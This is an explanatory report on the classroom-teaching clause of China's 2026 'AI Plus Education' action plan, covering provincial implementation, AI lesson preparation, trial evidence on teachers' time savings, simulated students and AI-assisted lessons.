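# AI before, during and after class in China's April 2026 "AI Plus Education" plan

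## What the plan says about teaching, and what force it has

The "AI Plus Education" action plan is the Chinese government's programme for bringing artificial intelligence into schools, universities and adult education by 2030. Five central agencies issued it in April 2026: the Ministry of Education, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning body), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Data Administration. The English name comes from Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026), a state news agency report that focused mainly on AI education for pupils and the public. In item 7 of the plan's sixteen, which is about teachers, the agencies call for the use of AI before, during and after class, in preparing and giving lessons, handling homework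 and studying how teachers teach.

China had spent about fifteen years equipping its schools with computers and networks before it issued the plan. Man's *The silicon blackboard* describes two earlier programmes, one for 2011–2020 and one launched in 2018, that brought schools broadband, interactive whiteboards and digital textbooks. In 2022 the education ministry opened the Smart Education of China platform (the "national platform"), an online service that offers courses, textbooks and, more recently, AI tools to schools across the country.

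The plan uses two technical terms throughout. A large model (大模型) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text or other data that can generate text, images or code. An agent (智能体) is an AI program, usually built on a large model, that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. For example, a teacher could ask a large model to write ten fractions exercises, while an agent might look up last week's homework results, pick out the recurring errors, write exercises on them and sort the exercises by difficulty.

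The official text, 教育部's *“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (2026), is document 教科信〔2026〕1号, dated 2 April 2026. The ministry posted it on its website on 10 April and held a press conference the same day. In July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version, Chinese Ministry of Education's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026).

The agencies base the plan on two higher documents. One is the outline for making China an "education powerhouse" between 2024 and 2035, which sets the long-term course for schools and universities. The other is the "AI+" opinions that 国务院 (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, sent to all provinces and ministries as document 国发〔2025〕11号. The opinions set national targets for the adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.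 The five agencies set no numerical target for education in 2030. They wrote only that a "deep integration" of AI and education should have basically taken shape by then.

### Item 7, clause by clause

Items 1 to 5 of the plan are about teaching people AI, from primary pupils to the general public, and include teacher training in item 5. Items 6 to 9 are about using AI, with one item each for students' learning, teachers' teaching, administration and scientific research. Items 10 to 12 cover computing power, data, models, applications and classrooms. The last four items cover research on education, funding and standards, international cooperation, and security. Item 7, on teachers' teaching, is a short paragraph of five sentences and a little over 200 Chinese characters.

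The opening sentence covers work "before class, during class, after class" (课前、课中、课后) and states the aim as reducing teachers' load and raising their efficiency (减负增效). A tool can achieve one without the other. Software that lets a teacher mark twice as many exercises in the same evening raises efficiency but does not reduce the time spent working. The agencies do not say which goal takes priority in such cases.

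The plan covers lesson preparation in the most detail. Its sentence on the subject calls for AI to help teachers prepare, to generate teaching materials automatically in several media (多模态, "multimodal", meaning text, pictures, sound and video), to improve lesson plans and to simulate how a lesson might run. The sentence ends with the term 人机共创备课, co-created lesson preparation, which means that a teacher and an AI system produce the lesson together. It also includes 学情分析, which CSET translates as "learning situation analysis" but is simpler to call learning analysis. This means using homework, tests and classwork to work out what a class or a student has and has not mastered.

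Item 7 does not define learning analysis, but *教师人工智能应用场景参考框架*, a reference list of teachers' AI uses, does. In one version, generative AI analyses student data, helps the teacher identify students' interests, prior knowledge and ways of thinking, and produces a report on which to base a lesson's aims and activities. Another version specifies the data as classroom behaviour, completed homework and questionnaires, and says teachers can also use the report during a lesson to change content or method. Item 7 is narrower, since the agencies put learning analysis in the sentence on preparation. But the data can only come from earlier lessons and homework, so the "before class" clause depends on what schools collect during and after class.

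The plan's term for teaching during the lesson is 人机协同教学, human-machine teaching. It calls for intelligent systems to "take part in" steps of the teaching (参与教学环节) and for developers to build highly interactive virtual experiments. The aims are a more immersive experience, feedback fitted to the individual, and better education in class. The plan doesn't specify how large a part the systems should take. Its wording covers both a program that reads a poem aloud and one that questions pupils for ten minutes while the teacher walks round the room.

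The plan says AI should help teachers manage homework (作业管理), and the agencies want to advance intelligent marking, question answering and tutoring (智能批改、答疑和辅导). Managing and marking homework by AI replaces work the teacher does alone, but in answering questions and tutoring, the software deals with the pupil directly, although the heading of that paragraph in the plan is about teachers. The plan covers scoring examination papers (评卷) separately in item 8, under administration, along with using AI to set papers and invigilate.

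Under the last part of item 7, schools are to use intelligent technology to analyse "classroom teaching behaviour" (课堂教学行为), practise evidence-based teaching research (循证教研) with AI, and build new forms of professional development. The stated purpose is to help teachers improve. Teaching research (教研) is a long-established Chinese practice in which teachers of a subject study lessons together, often with staff from a local research office. CSET's introductory note is blunter, listing more effective "classroom surveillance of teachers and students" among the plan's applications. That description may also draw on item 8, which covers the analysis of monitoring data for campus safety. But item 7 is compatible with CSET's reading, because it doesn't specify who may see the analysis of a lesson or whether a head teacher may use it in an appraisal.

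The verbs differ from clause to clause, and in Chinese policy documents the choice of verb usually matters. The agencies write of "realising" (实现) co-created preparation. For marking they use "advance" (推进), which normally means spreading an existing practice. For human-machine teaching they use only "explore" (探索), the usual word for something officials want tried before they commit themselves. They are not entirely consistent, since in item 12, on future classrooms, they write of "building" (构建) a human-machine teaching model. CSET's English translation obscures these differences by putting "shall" into almost every sentence. The Chinese sentences of item 7 have no subject and no word for "shall" or "must", so a reader of the English alone could easily mistake the paragraph for a regulation.

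Item 7 has no budget, no figure for how many teachers or lessons it should reach, and no date other than the plan's general horizon of 2030. It names no product, although item 9 names the Kejiaohui agent, which matches university inventions with companies. It also has no limits of its own, such as a rule that a teacher must check a machine's marks. Safeguards are in item 16 and in separate texts such as *教师生成式人工智能应用指引（第一版）*, a guide to teachers' use of generative AI. Such vagueness is common in central plans and lets a rich coastal city and a poor inland county follow the same sentence, but it also means that nobody could show in 2030 that item 7 had failed.

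### A notice, and the duty to write more plans

The plan's official file classes it as a 通知 (notice), a form Chinese agencies use to pass instructions to the offices below them. The covering letter includes the customary phrase 请认真贯彻落实, "please implement conscientiously". The notice's force comes from the administrative hierarchy, in which provincial education departments answer to the ministry and to their provincial governments, cities answer to provinces, and schools answer to the bureaus that run them. It is not a statute and contains no penalties, and a teacher could not cite it to demand or refuse a marking tool.

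The closing part uses the word 要, "must", for the duties of localities and schools. They must write "AI + education" into their development plans, draw up implementation plans that suit their own circumstances, and actively run demonstrations. These duties don't extend to whether any given teacher prepares lessons with AI, which is decided at lower levels. The agencies also announce a routine, data-based system for supervising use (基于数据的常态化应用监督机制). It seems likely to count log-ins and generated lesson plans, which are easier to count than hours saved or pupils helped, and this would give schools a reason to produce them.

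The agencies give few figures, and their provisions on funding commit no specific sum. In item 14 they encourage new forms of funding, "such as purchasing services", and a mixed system led by government with universities, companies and other social bodies taking part. In item 13 they call for long-term state and private capital to flow into education technology. Development and reform departments may support projects that qualify. In practice, a school's tools will often come from a local contract. For example, in 上海市教师教育学院's *数智教学应用支持服务招标文件* (2026), a tender from May 2026, Shanghai's teacher education institute invited bids for support services in digital and AI-assisted teaching, with a ceiling of 17 million yuan (roughly 2.5 million US dollars). It is unclear whether the national plan prompted that tender, but purchasing services is the method item 14 recommends.

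### What the ministry already had in April

Many of the programmes and tools behind the plan predate the notice. At the press conference on 10 April, Zhou Dawang, who heads the ministry's Department of Science, Technology and Informatization, presented the plan as the product of earlier trials. *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个* (陈, 2026) reports that the ministry began a programme on AI in education in 2024 and released an "intelligent" second version of the national platform in 2025. It also describes the platform's AI testing area (AI试验场), which has tools for teachers and students, including an agent called 育小苗 that the ministry credits with helping schools fit teaching to the pupil.

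In 2025 the ministry also selected 23 large models made for education and 14 more for particular subject fields. Zhou linked them to both a "teacher–machine–student" approach to teaching and new ways of doing research, so some of the 14 may serve university disciplines more than school subjects. Pilots were running in a combined total of more than 30 provinces, cities and universities.

These figures cover how many models the ministry picked and how many places take part, but not how many teachers use the tools in an ordinary week. The nearest thing to a usage figure that day came from Beijing. According to China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026), Li Yi, director of the city's education commission, put the "adoption rate" of AI across its schools at 87.7 percent at the end of 2025. The newspaper does not define adoption, so a school where one teacher generates worksheets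 might qualify. The long-term survey that Zhou mentioned, which follows people on a scale of 100,000 to assess how AI affects traditional teaching, would be more useful if the ministry publishes it. 陈 reported no findings from it.

The national platform is also the most direct way for the notice to affect classrooms, because teachers everywhere can use the tools on it without a local purchase. Under item 11, the agencies intend to set up a system for assessing what AI applications can do, select agents for different roles and situations in education, and put the best of them on the platform. A national test base is to help developers turn prototypes into usable products and supply shared resources such as maps of students' knowledge. Under item 10, the state itself is to develop large models for each stage of schooling, partly so that provinces do not each pay for a weaker version. The plan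 does not give the selection criteria, which matter a great deal for item 7 because choosing agents for fluent lesson plans will put different ones on the platform than choosing them for correct marking.

### How provinces and cities rewrote item 7

Local plans are the other main route, and some are older than the national one. Henan province issued its plan, 河南省教育厅's *河南省“人工智能+教育”三年行动计划（2025-2027年）* (2025), in March 2025, and its first task was already integrating AI with teaching. Since April 2026, Yunnan (by August), Gansu (by early September) and Hunan (in November) have also issued plans. Each of these three was signed by five provincial departments that closely correspond to the five agencies in Beijing.

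Gansu, a poor province in the north-west, went furthest in turning the national wording into targets. 尹 (2026) reported in *甘肃发布“人工智能+教育”行动计划* that human-machine teaching by the province's teachers should reach "basically full coverage" by 2030. The central agencies had asked schools to explore the practice, while Gansu expects nearly every teacher to take it up. The report gives no threshold for what counts, so the target could require one AI-assisted lesson a year or one a week.

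Gansu turned the last sentence of item 7, the national wording about helping teachers improve, into a quota. Every year, more than 10,000 young teachers, who have the least standing to object, are to go through an online "intelligent diagnosis" of their classroom teaching ability. *甘肃发布“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (苏, 2026) also lists milestones for 2028: at least two pilots that each cover a whole prefecture, at least 45 national and provincial AI education base schools, and at least 1,000 model cases of AI in education.

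Hunan stayed closer to the national text. Its plan for 2026–2030 has 18 tasks and sorts the uses of AI under six headings, one of them "smart teaching" (智教). *18项任务划重点！未来五年湖南将这样推进“人工智能+教育”* (沈, 2026) summarises that heading as a teacher–student–machine model and the exploration of "AI dual-teacher classrooms", in which an AI system works as a second teacher. These classrooms are again something to "explore", with no coverage target. For assessment, where AI may help to set and score papers, Hunan adds a review procedure involving both people and machines. Item 7 has no such check for homework.

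Hunan also gives more detail about funding than item 14 of the national plan. The province intends to pool existing budgets, let qualifying projects draw on local government special bonds, use a provincial investment fund and bring in private money. Like the national plan, it gives no total.

Yunnan approached item 7 mainly through teachers. The province wants to train all teachers and school heads in AI within three years, including practical training on the lesson-preparation and teaching tools of its provincial platform, as set out in 昆明日报's *云南全学段普及人工智能通识教育* (2026). It also plans at least 50 groups in which teachers from different schools jointly study AI in teaching. Skill with AI will count when schools choose teachers for awards. This gives teachers a personal reason to use the tools, which the national paragraph does not.

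The city of Jiaxing, in the wealthy coastal province of Zhejiang, presented a plan for 2026–2030 at the end of September. Unlike item 7, the plan includes the principle that the teacher leads and AI assists, so that pupils do not rely too much on the technology. The city also controls which AI products may enter schools. Jiaxing starts from a far stronger position than Gansu. *浙江嘉兴：人工智能加速融入教育教学全场景* (嘉兴市教育局, 2026) reports that the city already has 1,000 new-style teaching spaces and a data centre with more than 540 million education records. Since 2025 its trainers have held over 300 free sessions on AI in education, with a total attendance of more than 25,000. These are the education bureau's own figures, and they cover only facilities, records and attendance.

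The published accounts of these four provincial plans cover bandwidth, computing power, hours of AI lessons, model cases and training places. They include no target for teachers' working time and no other measure of burden reduction, which item 7 lists as the first purpose of the whole effort.

### The last steps to a school

Provinces pass the notice down by ordinary administrative means, many of them competitive. The education department of Fujian, on the south-east coast, invited cities, universities and schools to submit model cases in 2026 and cited the national plan as a reason. The practices it wanted to see included AI lesson preparation, interaction in class, learning analysis and homework set at several levels of difficulty (福建省教育厅, 2026). This list closely matches item 7 but adds the tiered homework. A second Fujian document, 福建省教育厅's *2026年义务教育阶段作业设计评选工作方案* (2026), sets out a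 homework-design contest for teachers of the nine compulsory school years, whose entries must show an innovative use of generative AI.

That contest pairs the national plan with the older "double reduction" policy, which aims to cut pupils' homework and private tutoring. The contest is meant to reduce the burden on pupils, but it gives the teachers who enter extra work, at least in the year of the contest. A department that collects model cases also learns little about the tools that teachers gave up on, because schools submit what went well.

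Training is the other common step. On 23 September 2026, the city of Xiangtan, in Hunan, brought together more than 500 officials, researchers, school managers and teachers for a lecture and practical exercises with AI tools. *湘潭：落实国家教育数字化战略 探索AI赋能教学新路径* (楚 and 周, 2026) lists the national notice, by number, as one of two documents the event was meant to carry out. News of Hunan's own education plan did not come until two months later, so the city had acted on the national notice without waiting for the province's version. *教育部：将实施“人工智能+教师发展”行动* (程, 2026) reported that the ministry had announced AI training for all teachers nationwide earlier in September.

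Conditions in schools are uneven. Two months after the notice was published, 新华网's *“AI+教育”，如何“加”出未来* (2026) reported on visits to schools in several regions, where there were both lively experiments and plain obstacles. Yu Liang, a professor of education at Southwest University, said that some tools were designed more for technical novelty than for how pupils learn, and fit badly into real lessons. Teachers described decent results in Chinese and English but poorer ones in mathematics and physics, where software still misread images and formulas. One pupil said that some teachers used AI only to make pictures and videos, much like the slides they had always shown. A teacher in a poorer area said that a class of 50 works in eight groups, with at most two tablets each.

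## Before class: preparing lessons with AI

In co-created lesson preparation, a teacher and an AI system work out a lesson together, starting from what the class already knows. The table below shows its four parts, as listed in item 7 of the plan. The agencies don't say whether a teacher must use all four. The table's details come mainly from the guide to teachers' use of generative AI and the reference list of teachers' AI uses, with some practical additions.

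| Part | What goes in | What the system does | What comes out | What the teacher checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning analysis | Homework and test results, classwork, questionnaires | Sorts the answers by topic and looks for common errors | A report on what the class has and has not mastered | Whether the data are recent and complete, and whether the labels fit the pupils |
| Generating materials | Topic, textbook pages, aims | Writes text and exercises, makes pictures, video or interactive pages | Slides, worksheets, courseware | Facts, formulas, pictures, difficulty, amount |
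| Improving the plan | A draft plan, the learning report, preferred methods | Suggests changes to order, questions and activities | A revised plan or a list of suggestions | Whether the plan still serves the aim and fits the time |
| Simulating the lesson | The plan and a description of the pupils | Plays the pupils and answers the teacher | A rehearsal, with advice | Whether real pupils would react that way |

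The guide bans teachers from using generated material without reviewing it. They have to check its facts and values, adjust it to the class, and send anything on ethnic, religious or ideological matters to the responsible office in the school. Before analysing results, they must remove sensitive details such as pupils' names.

Simulation is the vaguest of the four parts. The closest match in the guide is "skills practice", in which an AI system plays a pupil or a parent while the teacher rehearses handling demanding questions or an unexpected incident. The guide lists this under research and professional growth, so a teacher might practise without a particular lesson in mind.

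A general chatbot generates materials from what it learned in training, which may not match the local textbook. Tools made for schools often look up the textbook first. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool that works this way in government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. The developers scanned the textbooks for four subjects, cut the text into short passages and indexed them by chapter. For each lesson, the program finds the relevant passages and gives them to a large model along with the request. This makes the plan less likely to cover the wrong content, though the model can still misread the passages or add to them.

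"Several media" can include more than slides. At a trade fair for school equipment in Changsha in November 2026, staff of the Chinese AI company iFlytek demonstrated a tool on a lesson about 卖炭翁, a Tang-dynasty poem about an old charcoal seller. According to 人民日报海外版's *AI来到教学一线，如何帮助教师轻装上阵？* (2026), an agent quickly built interactive courseware in which pupils "travel" back to the old capital, Chang'an. The teacher doesn't need to program and can describe the idea aloud. But the company chose the example, and a teacher would still have to decide whether a virtual visit to Chang'an helps pupils read the poem.

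A downloaded plan is written without knowledge of the class, whereas in co-creation, information about the pupils and the teacher's own aims shape the plan from the start. Using AI doesn't guarantee co-creation. A request such as "write a 40-minute lesson on bar charts" produces something very close to a downloaded plan, even if the text is new. A teacher can also do much of what item 7 asks for without AI, by downloading a plan and rebuilding it around last week's homework. In Shiksha Copilot, which falls somewhere between downloading and co-creation, human curators correct the AI's drafts, and teachers then adapt these shared plans to their own classes.

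### One lesson, from questionnaire to plan

Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary School in Beijing tried using AI to help prepare lessons for a fourth-grade mathematics unit on presenting and analysing data. Nine teachers and 346 pupils in eight classes took part. The school's account is in *北京市基础教育领域人工智能应用典型案例集* (2025), a casebook from the city's digital education centre (北京市数字教育中心).

The teacher first chose cases from a collection of AI teaching resources that were close to the pupils' lives, such as library loans and weather records. Before the lesson, pupils answered a questionnaire through a chat assistant. The system sorted their answers and sent the teacher a map of the class's weak points. In one round, 60 percent of pupils confused the uses of bar charts and line charts, so the teacher added a stage to the lesson for comparing the two.

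The cases suited this well. A bar chart is better for comparing loans of different kinds of book, and a line chart for following temperatures over a week. A teacher could ask pupils to draw each set of data with the less suitable chart and explain what is harder to see. The class could then move on to the unit's main problem, choosing players for a basketball shooting team from their past scores. Pupils had to decide whether the best score or the trend mattered more. The plan ended with homework at two levels of difficulty.

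In this example, the software counted the errors, and the teacher decided to spend part of the lesson on them. During testing, the teachers also found some of the AI's explanations of data too technical for their pupils, so the developers simplified the wording.

The school reports that preparation time fell from two or three hours per lesson to between 30 minutes and an hour. It had no comparison classes, and schools that submit cases to an official casebook have reason to choose flattering figures. The two figures also cover different work, since the earlier one includes collecting cases and designing activities, while the later one covers matching material from the library and analysing the class. The school and a technical team had already put work into building that library.

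Learning analysis can be much simpler than this. Before a lesson on scheduling tasks, a teacher at another school in the casebook gave pupils a questionnaire about making tea. Most pupils (85 percent) had some experience making it, but only 30 percent could say that one can do other things while the water boils. So the teacher built the lesson around doing tasks at the same time, which cut the tea-making from 14 minutes to 11. The teacher could probably have arrived at much the same plan with a paper questionnaire and a show of hands.

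### What the teacher has to supply

Mo Weihong teaches morality and law, a compulsory school subject, at a primary school in Xiangtan, Hunan. At first she used a general-purpose AI, but its lesson plans repeatedly fell short of what she needed. All schools use the same textbook for the subject, but each adds its own requirements. For example, one lesson has to include local legal cases, and another has to match the school's moral-education theme for the term. A model can't account for these requirements unless someone supplies them.

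*让AI成为教师教学的“好助手”* (杨, 2026) reports that Mo's solution was to "train" the system before asking it for anything. She gradually gave it material on the topic, the school's requirements and her own earlier plans, and it then produced lesson plans, preview sheets and worksheets that met the requirements. "Training" here most likely means supplying documents for the model to consult, since changing the model itself takes technical work that few teachers do. Mo now visits nearby schools to help colleagues set up their own assistants, but the same report says teachers who have got this far are still rare.

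Some research supports her method. *Beyond Tools* (2025) cites a study of language teaching in which AI-generated lesson plans improved when the user added context and specific detail over several requests. But a system that works from a teacher's old plans will tend to repeat her habits, including any bad ones.

Zhang Meiya, a teacher at Beijing No. 13 Secondary School, had to teach a lesson on citizens' rights and responsibilities, which can easily become abstract. She used the school's AI system to prepare case studies closer to her students' lives, including disputes over privacy in smart homes and the spread of AI-generated fake news. According to Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026), the school's agent also analyses weeks of participation, homework and quiz results and writes question sequences for students at different levels, which teachers review and refine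 before use.

Zhang already had the topic and needed examples. AI can generate these easily, but they need careful checking because an invented dispute can sound real and still misstate the law. Mo's main contribution was what she told the system beforehand, whereas Zhang's was probably choosing cases and judging whether each one illustrated a right or a duty.

### How much time it saves

The strongest evidence on preparation time comes from England, where the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in schools, has paid for two randomised trials. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first, which involved 259 science teachers at 68 schools. The researchers randomly assigned schools to have their teachers either use ChatGPT, with an online guide, or avoid generative AI. The ten-week trial covered lessons for Years 7 and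 8 (ages 11 to 13).

In the second half of the trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31 percent less than the 81.5 minutes in the other group. EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* gives this result a high security rating, meaning strong confidence in it. A panel of experts who did not know how the teachers had made their materials found no sign of a difference in quality. Most teachers used ChatGPT for only one or two parts of a lesson, typically quiz questions or ideas for activities.

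The second trial is more relevant now that teachers have many AI tools to choose from. It tested Aila, a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, England's government-backed provider of teaching resources. The teacher enters the school year, subject and topic, Aila generates activities and a proposed aim that fits the national curriculum, and the teacher then refines the plan. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes the trial, which took place in autumn 2025 with 464 primary teachers at 108 schools. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, but not Aila.

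EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* reports that teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the comparison group's 3.3 hours. Independent assessors found the Aila group's materials no worse. But these teachers used Aila for only around 7 percent of lessons in an average week, and less as the term went on. Fewer than one in five thought it had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching.

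Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, attribute the entire saving to that 7 percent of lessons. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7 percent is fewer than two, so Aila would have to save nearly half an hour on each. This is plausible for lessons planned from scratch, which Aila was built for. Oak's chief executive, John Roberts, told Hills and Henkel that such planning takes especially long for teachers new to the job, and new teachers were among those who gained most.

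Part of the gap may have arisen because the organisers asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website, but only one group had Oak's AI tool to use instead. The figures also come from weekly diaries kept by teachers who knew which group they were in. Both points make the exact number of minutes saved less certain, but they seem unlikely to account for savings of a quarter to a third in two separate trials.

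*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, supports the same conclusion, though it found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. In the lesson-planning studies that met this standard, teachers spent less time planning without lowering the quality of their lessons.

The Indian study is larger but gives weaker evidence of cause and effect. Dennison and colleagues drew on surveys, interviews and system logs to study 1,043 teachers who used Shiksha Copilot between December 2024 and March 2025. Planning time and stress fell, and teachers reported more activity-based lessons. Part of the benefit came from the tool helping teachers produce the written plans that their administrators required. A Chinese school that requires written plans might see a similar saving, though requiring fewer plans would also save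 that time.

The Chinese figures on time are weaker because they come from schools' own reports, like the one from Beijing, and from surveys, including one in which 81 percent of teachers said that AI saves preparation time. The English results may not carry over directly, because Chinese teachers often prepare lessons in subject groups and, in subjects such as Mo's, share a single textbook. They may therefore plan fewer lessons from scratch, which is where Aila seems to have saved the most time. The ministry could test this fairly easily by giving a new tool on the national platform to randomly chosen schools first.

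Both English trials measured time and the quality of materials, not whether pupils learned more. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a controlled study that did measure learning. One group had lessons planned by ChatGPT and the other had lessons planned by teachers, and both took a 25-question test before and after. Their final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). This does not establish the paper's conclusion that the AI plans were "at least as effective", because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The result is compatible with somewhat better or somewhat worse learning.

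EEF's next trial may provide more evidence about what happens in the classroom. *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend on lesson planning* describes the trial, a study of short guidance on using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in English colleges from February to May 2027. The researchers plan to observe lessons and collect diaries and materials.

### Errors and sameness

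Even when average quality is equal, some plans may not be safe to use. The published summaries of the English trials report overall quality but not the number of factual errors. Studies of particular settings show more clearly where generated plans fail. In Karnataka, the English-language plans were highly reliable, but the versions in Kannada, the state's main language, needed extensive language corrections. *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025) cites earlier studies in which generated plans often lacked local relevance and finer reasoning about how to teach.

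Newer models probably make fewer plain mistakes than the ones in these studies. But better general knowledge won't help them match lessons to local needs, such as the legal cases a school in Xiangtan wants its pupils to discuss. In the Aila trial, teachers with less confidence in their subject knowledge were among those who saved the most time, and they may also be the most likely to miss errors in an unfamiliar topic.

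It is harder to measure whether AI makes lessons more alike. One teacher told 杨 that AI gives standardised answers and that lessons might lose their own style if teachers always follow them. Some evidence supports this worry. Dennison and colleagues cite comparisons in which AI-generated content often reinforced rigid teaching formats and rarely allowed for differences between learners. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) summarises a music education study in which teachers struggled to tell AI plans from human ones but still scored the human plans higher. They looked for specific detail and signs that the author knew a classroom, which a generic request to AI leaves out.

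But AI isn't the only source of uniformity. Karnataka's education department requires every lesson to follow the same five phases, from engaging pupils' interest to evaluating what they have learned, and the developers built that format into the tool. China's shared textbooks have a similar effect. Comparing AI plans with those the same teachers wrote before would show how much uniformity AI adds, without exaggerating it by assuming that every earlier lesson was original.

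### Do simulated pupils behave like real ones?

A rehearsal with simulated pupils is useful as a forecast only if they get stuck where real pupils would. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) includes one encouraging study, in which simulated students' results had a correlation of 0.72 with real data (1 would be a perfect match in pattern). This means the simulation captures about half of the variation (0.72 squared is 0.52), which is enough to help a teacher pick out weak test questions, but real results could still differ considerably from the forecast.

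Most of the other evidence is less favourable. Large models are good at schoolwork, and it is hard to make them imitate a weak student convincingly. Asked to play a nine-year-old who confuses bar charts with line charts, a model might choose the wrong chart but then explain the mistake more clearly than a child that age could. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cites work in which strong models consistently outperformed average students. It warns against assuming that a model thinks like a student just because it is prompted to act as one.

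*StudentSim* (2026) reports that researchers have also compared simulated and real students directly and found systematic differences in how many problems they solve and which errors they make. In other work it cites, instructors found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next. A teacher who rehearses with them may become overconfident because they pay closer attention than a real class would.

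*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that hardly any work has thoroughly tested how closely simulated students resemble real ones. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that for a simulation to be valid, its developer has to specify what the simulated learner knows and how teaching should change it. Specifying this would tie simulation to learning analysis. A simulated class based on the errors in last week's homework is more likely to be realistic than one based on the phrase "an average fourth-grader".

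*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) stresses that a simulation valid for one use may not be valid for another. A teacher can practise asking follow-up questions with a fairly crude simulated pupil. Predicting whether a class of 45 will understand an explanation is much harder, because the children also distract and copy one another. For now, a short quiz given to the actual class is probably a better guide than a simulation to where the lesson will go wrong.

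### When the teacher changes two lines

Jin Wenyang, a physics teacher in Tianjin, told 杨 that teachers should first form their own approach and framework, then use AI to add ideas and refine details, instead of asking for a finished plan. He probably wouldn't call it co-creation if a teacher asked AI for a complete plan, changed two lines and taught it. He also wants teachers to work out a lesson's central questions themselves.

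Teachers elsewhere make a similar distinction. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine of the teachers accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives. They were willing to let AI prepare activities and materials but wanted to decide the lesson's purpose themselves. The sample is small, and the researchers did not observe the teachers at work.

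Farooq and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether teachers can check the result. Teachers hand over part of a task when a standard outside the model, such as a textbook or marking scheme, defines a correct result and they can apply it themselves. Checking takes subject knowledge and time, and the private schools in the study gave teachers more support for it than the government schools did.

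On this view, the number of edited lines is a poor test. If one of the two lines is the learning objective, changing it may alter the whole lesson. Mo might change only two lines because she has already given the system her school's requirements and years of her own plans, so much of her contribution came before the draft existed. A teacher who typed in a chapter title and skimmed the result has contributed almost nothing, and changing two words in the introduction doesn't make the plan a joint work.

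A workable test is whether the teacher set the aim, supplied something about this particular class and checked the draft against the textbook. If the teacher did all three, changing two lines of the draft is enough. Doing none of them is in effect downloading a plan that no one has checked. The Chinese guide requires less, ruling out the use of a plan without review but allowing a teacher to use a generic plan after reading it carefully and finding little to change.

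The finished plan might look the same in both cases, so a school that wanted to tell them apart would have to look at what the teacher gave the AI, or ask why the lesson spends ten minutes on one point and two on another. Asking is probably better, since requiring every teacher to file their prompts would create paperwork and use up some of the time that AI had saved.

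## During class: AI taking part in the lesson

In human-machine teaching, an AI system carries out some steps of the lesson. The plan doesn't specify how much the AI should do, and schools vary widely. When a blackboard turns a sketch into a three-dimensional shape, the teacher still does the teaching, but an AI opponent that debates a whole class takes over part of it.

The reference list of teachers' AI uses includes setting up a situation for pupils to explore, supplying a chain of questions, joining the class as a teaching assistant, and playing a character who draws pupils into open discussion. These uses can be sorted by how much the AI does. It may only display something, practise with pupils, answer their questions, or lead a step of the lesson by setting what the class has to respond to.

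### From a blackboard to a debating opponent

In a seventh-grade mathematics lesson at No. 13 Middle School in Zhengzhou, Henan, the teacher drew a flat figure by hand and a smart blackboard produced a matching cube that the class could watch rotate, separate and unfold. Guangming Daily's *AI进课堂，带来哪些变化* (2026) presents this as a way to make abstract geometry concrete. A chalk drawing shows a cube from only one angle. A flat cut through a cube can leave a face with three, four, five or six edges, and few teachers can draw all of these freehand.

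Geometry software has offered movable solids for many years, so the gain is mainly speed, as the teacher can follow up a pupil's question without having built the model the evening before. This may matter more in a small school, where few colleagues share the preparation. *目光投向老师 AI重置教室* (2026) describes a mountain school in Zhejiang with 72 pupils that uses a similar board, made by iFlytek, for function graphs and moving geometry models. Neither report gives test results.

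Lu Yuxiao, an English teacher in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, has pupils practise with AI-generated characters that speak English, according to Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026). The characters mainly give each pupil more time to speak. If 50 pupils took turns speaking with their teacher throughout a 40-minute lesson, each would get 48 seconds. With enough devices, they could all speak at once. But classrooms at one of the Shenyang schools Xinhua visited share only a handful of tablets, so most pupils there would still have to wait.

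At that school, Cao Wanying had her Chinese class generate portraits of Zhuge Liang, the strategist in the classic novel *The Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. To get a convincing picture, pupils had to discuss his looks, his clothes and the period he lived in, so they still did the thinking about the character themselves. An advantage over drawing him in pencil is that an image generator fills in whatever a description leaves out, perhaps with a hat from the wrong dynasty, and the class can then see what it forgot to specify. Lu uses such errors deliberately. When a generator drew a character named Kitty as a cat, she used the picture to explain the limits of what machines understand.

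Physical education offers a clear example of individual feedback. At a primary school in Chongqing, a sixth-grader finishes a standing long jump and immediately sees the height and take-off angle of her jump on a screen, while the system replays it frame by frame and gives spoken advice. A teacher watching 50 jumps can't measure angles. 新华网 also describes a secondary school in the city where pupils tick answers in their textbooks with digital pens. The whole class's results appear on screen in a little over ten seconds, which helps the teacher decide whether to explain something again. In Shenyang, pupils upload their calligraphy for instant comments. Calligraphy is harder to assess than a jump because it is partly a matter of taste and can't simply be measured.

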